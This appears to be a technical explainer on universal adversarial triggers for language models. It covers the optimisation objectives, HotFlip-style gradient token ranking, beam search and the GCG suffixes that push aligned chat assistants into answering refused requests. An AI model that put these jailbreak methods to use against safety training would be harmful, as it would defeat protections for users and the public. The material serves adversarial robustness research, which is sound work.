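# Universal adversarial triggers for language models: how they are found, tested and transferred

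## What a universal trigger is and what it is optimised to do

A universal adversarial trigger is a short, fixed sequence of words or word fragments that changes a language model's output when added to almost any text. To build one, a person picks the output they want and runs a search for a sequence that causes it across many different inputs. In the standard example, from *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) trained a small neural network to sort sentences from film reviews into positive and negative, then searched for three words that would make it label positive sentences negative. The search found "zoning tapping fiennes". Adding those words to the front of a sentence that calls a film "thoroughly delightful" switches its label to negative. Across the positive sentences, the trigger cuts the network's accuracy from 86.2%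 to 29.1%.

None of the three words expresses an opinion of a film, and a person would probably skip over them as a printing error. Nobody planted them in the training data either, which separates a trigger from a backdoor, a hidden response that an attacker builds into a model by tampering with its training. The attack on the film-review network used only text and did not change the network's weights.

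Researchers have since built triggers for question-answering systems, text generators and, from 2023, chat assistants trained to refuse harmful requests. The problem has the same overall form each time. The main difference is the loss, the formula that the search tries to minimise.

### Tokens, losses and gradients

A language model processes text as tokens, which can be words, parts of words or single characters, depending on the model. The full list of a model's tokens is its vocabulary. Papers often write a token as a "one-hot" vector, which is as long as the vocabulary and has a 1 at the token's position in the list and 0s everywhere else. A list position is of little use to the network, so it looks up each token in a table of embeddings. An embedding is the vector that represents a token in the model, and all later calculation starts from it.

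The calculation produces probabilities. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) gives the example of a film-review classifier. It correctly classifies "the year's best and most unpredictable comedy" as positive, with a probability of 0.91. For "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama", it assigns the correct label, negative, a probability of only 0.18.

A loss turns such a probability into a number that is low when the model gives high probability to a specified output. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which for a single label is minus the logarithm of the label's probability. With natural logarithms, the comedy review has a loss of 0.09 for "positive", and the drama review has a loss of 1.71 for "negative". The specified output need not be correct. The classifier gives the comedy review a probability of 0.09 for "negative", so the loss for that label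 is 2.41. Training changes the network's weights to lower the loss of correct answers, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the input, often to lower the loss of a wrong answer.

To find which change would help, the attacker uses the gradient, which measures how fast the loss would rise or fall if each number in the input changed slightly. This is straightforward for images, because a pixel can become slightly brighter, but a word such as "tapping" can only be replaced by another word. Behjati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out in *Universal Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* that the gradient with respect to a word is undefined, whereas the gradient with respect to its embedding exists, because embeddings lie in a continuous space. Trigger searches therefore compute the gradient at the embeddings and then look for a real token whose embedding lies in a favourable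 direction.

Computing a gradient requires access to the model's internals. NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, defines white-box access as full knowledge of a model's architecture and parameters. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and observe the outputs, which may include confidence scores or only the final label. Madsen and colleagues divide access more finely, according to whether a method only runs the model, also computes its gradient, also reads its embedding table, or uses every weight and operation. The 2019 trigger search needs the gradient and the embedding table, so in practice the attacker needs a copy of some model, though not necessarily the one they mean to attack.

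### From images to text

The word "universal" comes from work on images. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, asked whether one faint pattern could fool an image classifier on nearly every photograph. Earlier attacks tailored a pattern to a single picture, and the attacker had to solve a new optimisation problem for the next one. The new aim was a single pattern $v$ that meets two conditions:

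$$\|v\|_p \le \xi, \qquad \Pr_{x \sim \mu}\big(\hat{k}(x+v) \neq \hat{k}(x)\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

Here $\mu$ is the distribution of natural images and $\hat{k}(x)$ is the label that the classifier gives to image $x$. The first condition keeps the pattern small enough to escape notice. The second requires the label to change on at least a share $1-\delta$ of images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found such patterns for all six networks they tested, and attacking a new photograph only required adding the pattern to it. Many of the patterns also worked, though less well, on networks that were not used to compute them, so the researchers called them "doubly universal".

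Text attacks kept the second condition, and "universal" still means that an attack works on most inputs from some distribution, not on every possible input. The first condition had no direct equivalent because a word cannot be faint, so attackers limit the number of tokens instead. Wallace and colleagues describe a trade-off in length, since longer triggers work better but shorter ones are harder to notice.

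The use of gradients to choose among discrete tokens came from a different line of work. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) attacked a classifier of news stories by changing single characters. In a story about the centenary of Soweto, replacing the last letter of "mood" with a capital P changed the classifier's label from "World" with 57% confidence to "Sci/Tech" with 95%. HotFlip estimates the effect of every possible swap at once, using one forward pass through the network and one backward pass, which computes the gradient. This takes far less computation than running the classifier on each swap. However, each edit was chosen for one text and would have no particular effect on another.

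In 2019 two groups combined the ideas in parallel. Behjati and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the image perturbations, inserted fixed words into news stories and film reviews, and defined the insertion for any position in the text. Wallace and colleagues inserted words only at the start or end, but attacked question-answering and text-generation models as well as classifiers. Most later work on triggers builds on this second version.

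### What universality offers an attacker and an analyst

A universal trigger is built once, whereas an attack tailored to one input requires new work on the model each time. Others can then use the trigger without access to the model or technical skill, so one person can build it and pass it to thousands. Wallace and colleagues imagine someone adding a sentence to a fake news article so that a detector classifies it as legitimate, or altering a web page so that a home assistant reads out a vulgar answer. A fixed string suits the web-page case especially well because the attacker cannot know what a user will ask.

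Building the trigger still requires white-box access to some model. An attacker who lacks that access to the target can train a substitute model on similar data, build the trigger on it and hope that it also works on the target. NIST lists this method among the standard ways around black-box restrictions. How reliably it works for triggers varies a great deal with the choice of substitute and target.

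Universal triggers also help researchers study a model's general behaviour. Interpretability researchers distinguish local explanations, which concern one input, from global ones, which concern the whole model. Madsen and colleagues class ordinary adversarial examples as local. For instance, altering a letter in one news story reveals a weakness on inputs similar to that story. A sequence that changes the label on hundreds of unrelated reviews must reflect an association that the model applies generally, because it cannot depend on the peculiarities of any one review. Wallace and colleagues used triggers to expose biases that models had learned from their training data.

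Universal triggers had a precedent in a 2018 set of general rewriting rules, such as replacing "what" before a noun with "which", that change a model's answers while keeping the meaning of the text. Each rule applies only to text that contains the right words, whereas a trigger can go in front of any text. Triggers are limited as a research tool because it is not always clear why they work. Some contain an obvious clue, such as "because" in a trigger for questions that start with "why". But "zoning tapping fiennes" shows only that the film-review network has an exploitable weakness, not what that weakness is.

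### The objective

Wallace and colleagues put the task of finding a trigger into a formula, which in simpler letters reads

$$\min_{a}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\mathcal{L}(\tilde{y},\, f(a;\, x))\big]$$

Here $x$ is an ordinary input, such as a review, and $a$ is the trigger. The semicolon joins them, with the trigger in front. $f$ is the model, and $\tilde{y}$ is the target output, "negative" in the film example. $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss of that target output given what the model computes. $\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}$ is an average over inputs drawn from a distribution $D$, and "min" means choosing the trigger that makes this average smallest. Without the average, the formula would describe an ordinary attack on a single input.

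The search cannot average the loss over all possible reviews, so at each step it takes a batch of examples, puts the current trigger in front of each one, and averages the loss over the batch. The examples in the batch determine which inputs the trigger is universal over. If the goal is to make a model classify positive film reviews as negative, the batch contains only positive film reviews, and the trigger cannot be assumed to work on other text until someone tests it.

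The average loss also differs from the attacker's ultimate goal, a high attack success rate, which is the share of inputs on which the trigger causes the target output. Suppose one trigger gives "negative" a probability of 0.9 on half the reviews and 0.1 on the other half. It flips half of them, and its average loss is 1.20. Another trigger gives "negative" a probability of 0.45 on every review. It flips none, because "positive" is still more likely each time, but its average loss is only 0.80, so it scores better on the objective. Searches still use the loss because it changes smoothly and so has a gradient, while the success rate stays constant until the prediction for some review changes. This is one reason researchers evaluate a finished trigger by counting how often it succeeds rather than by its loss.

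### Raising one loss or lowering another

Some papers on triggers minimise a loss and others maximise one, because they measure the loss on different labels. Behjati and colleagues describe both versions. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a wrong label and minimises its loss, as in the objective above. In an untargeted attack, any wrong label will do, so the attacker maximises the loss of the correct one. HotFlip is untargeted, and picks the character swap with the largest estimated increase in the loss of the true label.

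With two labels, both versions push the same way. The probabilities of "positive" and "negative" add up to 1, so making the correct label less likely makes the wrong one more likely by the same amount. Both forms can appear in a single paper. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues, 2026) returns to the film-review task to look for more natural-sounding triggers. It states its goal as minimising the loss of the desired output, but its search maximises the classifier's loss on the true label, combined with a term that favours fluent phrases. The paper warns that this is contrary to the usual meaning of a loss.

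The targeted and untargeted forms push the prediction for each review in the same direction, but they weight the reviews differently. Let $q$ be the probability of the wrong label that the attacker wants. The targeted form minimises $-\log q$, and the untargeted form maximises $-\log(1-q)$. Raising $q$ from 0.01 to 0.02 on a review that is still classified correctly improves the targeted score by 0.69 but the untargeted score by only 0.01. Raising $q$ from 0.90 to 0.95 on a review that has already flipped improves the targeted score by 0.05 and the untargeted score by 0.69. The targeted form therefore gives more weight to reviews that have not yet flipped, so the two forms can produce different triggers even for the same classifier.

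With three or more labels, targeted and untargeted attacks differ, because an untargeted trigger can succeed by causing any wrong label. In practice, the errors tend to fall on one label. Behjati and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on a classifier with four news categories, and in every experiment the altered stories were concentrated in science and technology. With enough inserted words, accuracy fell to a low of about 25%, which is what a classifier scores on four equally sized categories if it gives every story the same label. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had found a similar pattern with images, where a few "dominant" labels accounted for most of the errors. They suspected that such labels occupy large regions of the space of images. A fixed addition that has to work on every input seems to push the model towards a single wrong label, even if the attacker doesn't specify one.

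### The loss for each task

For a classifier, $\mathcal{L}$ is the cross-entropy of the target label, $-\log p(\tilde{y} \mid a;\, x)$, and there is nothing to add.

Question answering takes more setting up. Wallace and colleagues used SQuAD, a collection of questions about short paragraphs in which every answer is a span, meaning a run of consecutive words copied from the paragraph. Models for this task do not compose an answer. They give each position in the paragraph a probability of being the start of the answer and another probability of being the end. An attacker who wants the answer "new york" to every question that asks "where" must therefore get those words into the paragraph, and the trigger carries them in. The attacker fixes "new york" as part of the trigger, and the search chooses only the tokens around it. The loss is the sum of two cross-entropies:

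$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_{\text{start}}(s) - \log p_{\text{end}}(e)$$

where $s$ and $e$ are the positions of "new" and "york". Both terms have to be small. A model that starts in the right place and runs on for another three words has returned some other answer. Universality here covers any paragraph and any question of one type, and each type (why, who, when and where) gets its own trigger and its own planted answer.

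With GPT-2, an early text generator from OpenAI, the target itself had to change. A label or a span is one definite thing that the model can produce whatever else the input contains. A generator continues the text in front of it, and a good one continues it grammatically. If the user has typed half a sentence about gardening, no trigger placed before it will make the model follow on with one particular sentence about something else. Wallace and colleagues relaxed the goal accordingly and aimed at a kind of content. The kind they chose was racist text, represented by a set $Y$ of target texts, and they minimised

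$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim Y}\Big[\sum_{i} \log\big(1 - p(y_i \mid a,\, x,\, y_{1:i-1})\big)\Big]$$

The model receives the trigger $a$, then a user's text $x$, then $y_{1:i-1}$, the first $i-1$ tokens of a target text $y$. It assigns the target's next token the probability $p(y_i \mid \ldots)$. As this probability $p$ rises, $\log(1-p)$ falls. The objective sums this logarithm over every token of the target and averages the result over target texts and user inputs, so a lower value means the target texts are more probable.

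Like cross-entropy, this objective rewards making the target tokens more likely, but its form is that of the untargeted score from the two-label case with the sign reversed. Raising a target token's probability from 1% to 2% barely changes the sum, while raising it from 90% to 95% lowers the sum by 0.69. A rare word that the model would hardly ever produce therefore has almost no effect on the search. This is tolerable for an attack aimed at content, since no particular word has to appear.

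The full set of racist texts is not available to anyone, and neither is the full set of user inputs. Wallace and colleagues first stood in for them with racist and non-racist tweets. They then tried something much cheaper: thirty hand-written target sentences averaging ten tokens each, with no user input at all, so that $x$ drops out of the formula. The results were similar. (A later replication gives the number of sentences as 32.)

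Thirty statements were probably enough because they share a theme, vocabulary and tone, and a gradient averaged over them favours whatever they have in common. More sentences of the same sort would add little. Leaving out the user's text worked because a trigger that sets the theme strongly enough can still have its effect when other words follow it, as they do in some of the published examples. The evidence for this second point is thinner, though, because the researchers gave GPT-2 the trigger alone when they counted how many of 100 outputs were racist or offensive.

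The replication also suggests that a handful of target sentences conveys a subject far more dependably than a claim about it. Heidenreich and Williams (2021), in *The Earth Is Flat and the Sun Is Not a Star*, also left user inputs out of the loss. They wrote sets of ten target sentences for or against a position on each of four disputed topics, among them vaccine safety and the shape of the Earth. On broad topics such as vaccines and climate change, most triggers made GPT-2 write about the subject. Controlling which side the text took was harder, and sentences that denied human-caused climate change still tended to produce triggers for text that affirmed it.

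Chat assistants brought a different obstacle and a different attacker. The 2019 scenarios involve tampering with text that somebody else will feed to a model. With a chat assistant, the attacker is usually the user, who has asked for something that the model is trained to refuse and adds a trigger, typically a suffix, to get an answer. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, considered using one complete harmful answer as the target output and rejected the idea. A request has many possible answers, and the one an attacker writes down may be an unlikely one for that model. A written-out answer also fits only one request, which defeats the purpose of a universal trigger. They settled on the opening of the reply, a first sentence in which the model agrees to help. In the notation used so far, with $x_j$ for a request and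 $y^{(j)}$ for the agreeing sentence that goes with it, the loss is

$$-\sum_{j} \sum_{i} \log p\big(y^{(j)}_i \mid x_j,\, a,\, y^{(j)}_{1:i-1}\big)$$

This loss is again ordinary cross-entropy, summed over the tokens of the target sentence and over a set of requests. Because the goal is now a specific sentence, a single improbable token is enough to keep the model from producing it. That token's contribution to the loss, $-\log p$, grows without limit as its probability $p$ approaches zero.

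In 2023 the case for targeting only the opening of a reply rested mostly on the intuition that a model that has begun by agreeing will probably continue to do so. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) offers an explanation. It presents evidence that safety training often changes a model's behaviour mainly over the first few tokens of its reply, where a refusal would begin, and that the protection fails once a reply starts in some other way. *ShallowDefend* (2026), which proposes a defence, still treats this as the accepted description of current models.

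The loss covers only the opening of the response, so a model can score well on it and then give a vague or harmless answer. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) minimised the same loss to build their triggers but used a separate model, Llama-Guard, to label each response as harmful or harmless.

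## How the search replaces tokens one position at a time

The objective defines a good trigger but not how to find one. The simplest method would be to try every possible sequence and keep the one with the lowest average loss. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and Wallace and colleagues used a six-token trigger on it. There are 50,257⁶, or about 1.6 × 10²⁸, such sequences, and a computer that tested a billion of them per second would need some 500 billion years. Longer sequences would take even more time to search. *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (Su, Nakov and Cardie, 2024) puts the number of 30-token sequences from a vocabulary of 32,500 at about 10¹³⁵.

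Trigger searches therefore replace one token at a time. Even this takes a lot of computation if the attacker tests every replacement. Six positions with 50,256 alternatives each require about 300,000 tests per pass, each test runs the model on a batch of examples, and the search must make many passes. The 2019 search by Wallace and colleagues uses the gradient to pick a few promising tokens at each position and runs the model only on those. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021), a survey, classes it as a hybrid that combines the speed of a gradient estimate with the accuracy of running the model.

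### Estimating the effect of a swap

The estimate comes from HotFlip, the character-swapping attack described above. Let $e$ be the embedding of the token that currently occupies one position of the trigger, and $e'$ the embedding of a possible replacement. If everything else stays the same, the loss depends only on this one embedding. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function near a point by its value at the point plus its slope times the distance moved:

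$$\mathcal{L}(e') \approx \mathcal{L}(e) + (e' - e)\cdot \nabla_e \mathcal{L}$$

The gradient $\nabla_e \mathcal{L}$ has one entry for each coordinate of the embedding, and the dot means multiplying the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding up the results. Moving $\mathcal{L}(e)$ to the other side gives the predicted change in the loss:

$$\Delta\mathcal{L} \approx (e' - e)\cdot \nabla_e \mathcal{L}$$

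To lower the loss of a target output, an attacker looks for the token with the most negative predicted change. At a given position, $e \cdot \nabla_e \mathcal{L}$ is the same for every candidate, so the ranking depends only on $e' \cdot \nabla_e \mathcal{L}$. One backward pass supplies the gradient, and scoring each token in the vocabulary then takes one dot product. *CamoDocs* (2026), an attack that plants documents in the collection a language model consults, still ranks replacement tokens this way.

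Ebrahimi and colleagues originally wrote the estimate in terms of one-hot vectors. Swapping token $a$ for token $b$ changes the 1 in $a$'s place to a 0 and the 0 in $b$'s place to a 1, so the predicted change is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_b} - \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_a}$$

where $x_a$ and $x_b$ are the entries of the one-hot vector for the two tokens. This is the same quantity. As Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, explain, looking up a token in the embedding table is equivalent to multiplying its one-hot vector by the table. The multiplication has a gradient, whereas the lookup does not. By the chain rule, $\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial x_b$ equals $e_b \cdot \nabla_e \mathcal{L}$, and subtracting the corresponding term for $a$ gives the embedding formula again. Some papers treat the choice between the two forms as a difference between methods.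 *GlitchMiner* (2024), which searches for tokens that make models malfunction, is one of them, but for a model with an ordinary embedding table both forms rank the tokens identically.

To make a trigger universal, Wallace and colleagues average the gradient over a batch of examples. This average equals the gradient of the average loss, so the formula predicts how a swap changes the loss across the whole batch. If a token helps a lot on one review but hurts on another, its score reflects only the net effect.

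### A worked example

Suppose a model's embeddings have only two coordinates, the current trigger token has the embedding (0, 0), and the batch contains two reviews. The gradient is (0.6, −0.3) on one review and (−0.2, 0.1) on the other, so the average gradient is (0.2, −0.1). The average loss is 1.50, and the vocabulary contains four possible replacements, A to D.

For token C, with the embedding (−1, 2), the predicted change is (−1 × 0.2) + (2 × −0.1) = −0.4. The predictions for the two reviews separately are −1.2 and +0.4, so C should help on one and hurt on the other. The table lists the predicted changes for all four tokens and the exact average losses that running the model would give.

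| Token | Embedding | Predicted change | Predicted loss | Exact loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | +0.1 | 1.60 | 1.72 |
| B | (−1, 0) | −0.2 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| C | (−1, 2) | −0.4 | 1.10 | 1.40 |
| D | (0, 1) | −0.1 | 1.40 | 1.46 |

The gradient ranks C first, but B has the lowest exact loss. If the search accepted the top-ranked token, the loss would be 1.40. Running the model on the top two tokens requires one more test, but it would find B and reach a loss of 1.36.

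In this example, each exact loss is the predicted loss plus 0.06 times the squared distance from the old embedding. The gradient gives the slope at the current token but not how the slope changes further away. C is more than twice as far from the old token as B, so the prediction for C is further off. *GlitchMiner* raises the same point about gradient searches in general, since a Taylor approximation is most accurate close to its starting point and swapping one word for another can move the embedding far from there. The formula also gives an advantage to tokens with long embedding vectors, because doubling a vector's length doubles its dot product with the gradient, whether or not the token has twice the effect.

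### The 2019 algorithm

The search by Wallace and colleagues runs as follows.

1. Choose the length of the trigger. In the attack on positive film reviews, a single word cut accuracy to 46%, while ten words cut it to 13%.
2. Fill every position with the same neutral token, which is the word "the", the sub-word "a" or the character "a", depending on the model. A three-word trigger starts as "the the the".
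3. Draw a batch of examples and attach the current trigger to each one.
4. Run the model forward to get the loss of the target output, then backward to get the average gradient at each position of the trigger.
5. At each position, rank the whole vocabulary by dot product with the gradient and keep the best $k$ tokens as a candidate shortlist.
6. Starting at the leftmost position, put each candidate into the trigger in turn and compute the exact loss on the batch. Keep the $b$ sequences with the lowest loss. The number $b$ is the beam size.
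7. Move one position to the right. Try every candidate for that position in each of the kept sequences, and again keep the best $b$. Continue to the last position.
8. Make the best sequence the new trigger and return to step 3 with another batch, until the trigger settles.

The gradient in step 4 is for the trigger as it was at the start of the pass. By the time the search reaches the last position, all the tokens to its left may have changed, so the shortlist for that position can be out of date. An outdated shortlist can leave out a good token, but the search still evaluates the listed tokens correctly because step 6 runs the model on the current sequence.

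The search needs one more step for models with sub-word tokens, because the attacker delivers the trigger as text and the model may split that text into different tokens from the ones the search chose. If the search placed "hel" next to "lo", the text might become the single token "hello". After each replacement in GPT-2's trigger, Wallace and colleagues converted the tokens to text and tokenized it again. They found that this rarely disrupted the search, since the triggers were only three to six tokens long.

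The settings varied with the task:

| Task | Starting trigger | Candidates per position ($k$) | Beam size ($b$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, word by word | "the the the" | 20 | 1 |
| Film reviews, character by character | "aaaa" | 20 | 3 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | "the" | 40 | 1 |
| Question answering (SQuAD) | "the", repeated | 20 | 5 |
| Text generation (GPT-2) | "a", six times | 100 | 1 |

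SNLI is a collection of sentence pairs, and the model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. A film-review classifier built on ELMo required the character-level attack. ELMo computes a word's embedding from the words around it, so there is no fixed table of word embeddings to rank, but it does have fixed embeddings for characters.

Wallace and colleagues kept these numbers low because they had little computing power, and suspected that larger ones would work better. They tested this for the shortlist length $k$ on the film-review classifier, with a five-word trigger and a beam of 1, and found that a longer shortlist greatly improved the attack. With a shortlist of one, the search would always accept the gradient's top-ranked token, as in the example where it ended up with C.

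### What each part costs

With the settings for GPT-2, one pass over the trigger takes 6 × 100 = 600 exact tests, about one five-hundredth of the number needed to test the whole vocabulary. The three-word film-review trigger needs only 60. Question answering needs the most tests of the word-level attacks because of its beam. For a ten-word trigger that includes a two-word planted answer, the search fills eight positions, with 20 tests at the first and 100 at each of the other seven, for a total of 720.

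For the smallest GPT-2, ranking the whole vocabulary at one position takes less than a thousandth of the computation needed to test one candidate exactly. The model's embeddings have 768 numbers each, so ranking all 50,257 tokens takes about 39 million multiplications. Running the model on a single token takes roughly one multiplication for each of its 117 million weights. An exact test with thirty target sentences of about ten tokens, each preceded by the six-token trigger, runs the model on about 480 tokens, which takes about 56 billion multiplications. The backward pass that supplies the gradient takes more computation than the ranking, but one pass serves all six positions.

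Exact tests therefore take up nearly all the computing time in this search and its successors. *GPT, But Backwards* (2025) tries to reconstruct a language model's input from its output, and one of the methods it uses is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a 2023 search that also shortlists tokens by gradient and then tests them. A single run with 700 steps and 700 candidates per step takes roughly 490,700 forward passes.

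HotFlip saves even more computation by skipping the exact tests, but it then has to rely on the estimate for every choice. For a text of $L$ characters and an alphabet of $|V|$, a beam search over $r$ edits with beam size $b$ needs on the order of $br$ forward passes and as many backward passes. Testing every edit exactly would take on the order of $brL|V|$ forward passes. For 20 edits to a text of 200 characters, with an alphabet of 70 and a beam of 10, that means 200 forward passes instead of 2.8 million.

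### What beam search adds

A search that changes one token at a time can miss a pair of tokens that work only in combination. Suppose a trigger has two positions, the vocabulary has two tokens, $a$ and $b$, and the losses are 2.0 for $aa$, 2.1 for $ba$, 2.2 for $ab$ and 0.9 for $bb$. Starting from $aa$, either single replacement raises the loss, so a search that keeps only the best sequence stays at $aa$. With a beam of 2, the search keeps both $aa$ and $ba$ after the first position. At the second position it tries $b$ in each of them and finds $bb$.

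HotFlip scores each sequence in the beam by adding up the estimated effects of all the edits so far. Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018), in *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, got better results by adding the estimate for the next edit to the exact loss after the edits already made. The trigger search ranks every sequence in the beam by its exact loss.

Wallace and colleagues found that beam search substantially improved attacks on question answering but helped little or not at all in classification. They do not explain the difference, but one plausible reason is that a question-answering trigger has to resemble the text around an answer, which depends on how its words fit together. When they shuffled the words around the planted answer in their "why" trigger, its success rate dropped from 31.6% to an average of 1.7%. Word order mattered less for the other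 question types, though, and the "where" trigger fell only from 42.9% to 34.8%. In a film-review trigger, each word may push the label in the same direction on its own, so choosing the words one by one would lose little.

Other experiments on classifiers make the result look less general. In the original HotFlip experiments on news stories, beam search fooled the classifier on more than 90% of texts even when the wrong label had to reach a confidence of 0.9, and greedy search did worse, especially at high confidence. Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019), in *White-to-Black*, used HotFlip to alter characters in abusive comments until a classifier stopped labelling them toxic. The attack needed an average of 13.8 character changes with a beam of 1, 4.6 with a beam of 5 and 4.5 with a beam of 10. Nearly all of this gain came from the most difficult 15% of comments, which consisted mostly of repeated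 profanities. On the other 85%, the averages were 2.24, 2.18 and 2.16. A wider beam seems to help when an attack needs many coordinated changes, which a three-word trigger against a weak classifier does not need.

Gil and colleagues point out that the gradient estimate "is not guaranteed to be correct", and they also tested a variant called HotFlip+, which uses the gradient to discard poor edits and then runs the classifier on many of the rest. With a beam of 3, HotFlip+ needed only 3.2 changes per comment, but each change took almost four times as long as with ordinary HotFlip and a beam of 10, and a complete attack took 2.8 times as long. The extra time may not be worthwhile for an attack on a single comment, but a universal trigger only has to be built once.

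### How good the estimate is

In the most cited check of the estimate, from the 2018 translation study, Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou used a German-to-English model that reads its input character by character. They changed one character in every word of each test sentence, choosing the change with the largest estimated effect, then compared the true increase in the loss with the sum of the estimates. The rank correlation was 0.61, where 1 means that the two orderings agree completely and 0 means that they are unrelated. The true increases also varied more than the estimates, which the researchers attribute to the linear approximation.

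This figure is weaker evidence about trigger searches than it appears, because it compares whole sentences after many simultaneous changes, whereas a trigger search compares candidate tokens at one position. Longer sentences contain more changes and so tend to have larger totals on both measures, which may explain part of the correlation. The test also covers only changes that the estimate had already ranked first, so it can't be used to determine how often a better change ranked lower.

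Su and colleagues compared each token's rank according to the gradient with its true rank. They attacked dense retrievers, which are search systems that turn queries and passages into vectors and return the passages whose vectors best match the query's. They wanted a 30-token passage that the system would return for as many unrelated queries as possible, a problem much like finding a universal trigger. The gradient's top-ranked token was the best replacement only 9% of the time, but the best replacement was among the gradient's top ten 58% of the time.

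The ten tokens ranked highest by the gradient include the best one six times out of ten, while ten tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of tens of thousands would include it less than 0.1% of the time. The gradient is therefore very informative, but its top-ranked token is usually not the best one. Missing the best token may not matter much, since the second-best or third-best may be nearly as good.

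In interpretability research, Cardoso and colleagues got a less favourable result when they searched for prompts that strongly activate a chosen feature inside Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. A feature here is a direction in the model's internal activations that corresponds to some pattern in the text. The researchers sampled replacements from the 1,024 tokens ranked best by gradient and recorded which ones improved the prompt. A token near the bottom of this list was about as likely to help as one near the top, but the top ranks accounted for a disproportionate share of the total gain.

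Cardoso and colleagues also tried tokens that the model considered likely in that position, ignoring the gradient. Many of these improved the prompt despite poor gradient rankings, and those with the worst rankings were mostly punctuation and formatting tokens. The gradient estimate is probably less accurate in their task than in a typical trigger search, because some features respond to only one token in the vocabulary, and the gradient at an unrelated token gives little indication of which token that is.

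A more practical test is to remove the gradient and measure how much worse the attack becomes, as Arockiaraj and colleagues did on film reviews. Without a trigger, the classifier recognised 91.0% of positive reviews. The gradient-guided 2019 search reduced this to 8.6%, while drawing candidate words at random and choosing among them by exact loss reduced it to 11.3%. The gap was wider for negative reviews, where accuracy fell from 89.3% to 9.3% with the gradient and to 20.3% without it. The task was easy for random drawing because the search could use openly judgemental words, as in the random trigger for positive reviews, "pointless sooooo lifeless". The vocabulary contains many such words, so a moderate number of random draws will turn up a few.

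Su and colleagues made the same comparison on retrievers, counting how often the planted passage appeared among the first 20 results for new queries. Against a retriever called Contriever, it appeared 91.1% of the time with candidates shortlisted using the gradient and 80.2% with random candidates. Against another, ANCE, the rates were 65.7% and 31.0%. Both methods reached only about 2% against a third retriever, which was trained on the same collection of questions that supplied the queries. The benefit of the gradient thus depends heavily on the model, and appears to be greatest where good replacements exist but are too rare to find by chance.

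### Getting stuck, and starting again

A search eventually reaches a trigger that no shortlisted candidate improves. What happens next depends on the order in which the search visits the positions. Su and colleagues examined a later adaptation of HotFlip, used to attack retrievers, that picks one position at random in each step and tests the candidates there. If none of them lowers the loss, the passage stays the same, and the next step may pick the same position and repeat the same tests. With two positions, the chance of this is one half. Once every position has failed, the search keeps repeating failed tests until it runs out of steps.

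Their remedy is to test the five best-ranked tokens at each of the 30 positions, rather than 150 candidates at one random position, and make the single best replacement. If none of these tokens helps, the search moves on to those ranked sixth to tenth, and so on down the list. This raised the success rate against ANCE by 15 to 17 percentage points. The improvement was small on most other retrievers, and in a few cases the random version did better.

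The 2019 search goes from left to right and covers every position once per pass, so it avoids revisiting one position by chance. It also draws a new batch for each pass, so a trigger that no replacement improves on one batch may still be improved on the next. Neither feature helps with combinations like $bb$ in the earlier example, where two tokens have to change together. The usual precaution is to run the search several times from random starting points and keep the best result.

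Wallace and colleagues started the search from different places and found that all the runs ended with a similar loss, though not necessarily with the same words. Starting from the token closest to the average of all embeddings, instead of from "the", made no real difference either. They concluded that many effective triggers exist for the same model and target. If only one sequence worked, some runs would have missed it and finished with a much higher loss.

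Cardoso and colleagues got a different result with GCG on Gemma. They started several runs from the same prompt, varying only the random choices made during the search. The final activations were often far apart, with a median spread equal to 20% of the strongest activation that the feature showed on ordinary text. Runs that began with text written by a language model beat runs that began with random tokens in 62% of cases. The two findings are compatible because the targets differ in difficulty. Many words will push a film-review classifier towards "negative", but only a narrow set of texts will fully activate a specific feature. The researchers had also weighted this experiment towards features on which GCG had already struggled.

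### Stepping through embedding space

An older approach adjusts the embedding in small steps, as one might adjust the pixels of an image. At each step, the attacker moves the embedding in the direction given by the gradient, usually to a point that matches no word, and then replaces it with the nearest real word. This is called projected gradient descent because each step ends by projecting the result back onto the set of permitted points.

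Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, used an early form of this search against a film-review classifier. For a given word, they worked out whether each coordinate of the embedding should rise or fall to make the current label less likely. They then chose the dictionary word whose embedding differed from the original in the pattern of rises and falls closest to this. Behjati and colleagues extended the idea to universal triggers. They start with random words and go through the training examples one at a time. For each example, they move every trigger word along the gradient and replace it with the vocabulary word whose embedding points in the most similar direction. Inserting a single word found this way, "abandonware", cut the accuracy of their news classifier from 93.4% to 49.7%.

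This approach is closer to HotFlip's ranking than it looks. Wallace and colleagues tested a version that picks the word at the smallest straight-line distance from the point $e - \alpha \nabla_e \mathcal{L}$, where $\alpha$ is the step size. Expanding the squared distance and dropping the terms that are the same for every word shows that this selects the word with the lowest value of

$$(e' - e)\cdot \nabla_e \mathcal{L} + \frac{1}{2\alpha}\,\|e' - e\|^2$$

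The first term is HotFlip's predicted change in the loss. The second is a penalty for distance, which grows as the step size shrinks. In the worked example, a step size of 1 leads to the point (−0.2, 0.1). The nearest word to that point is the old one at (0, 0), so the search keeps it. A step size of 5 selects B, the best replacement, and a step size of 20 selects C, as HotFlip does.

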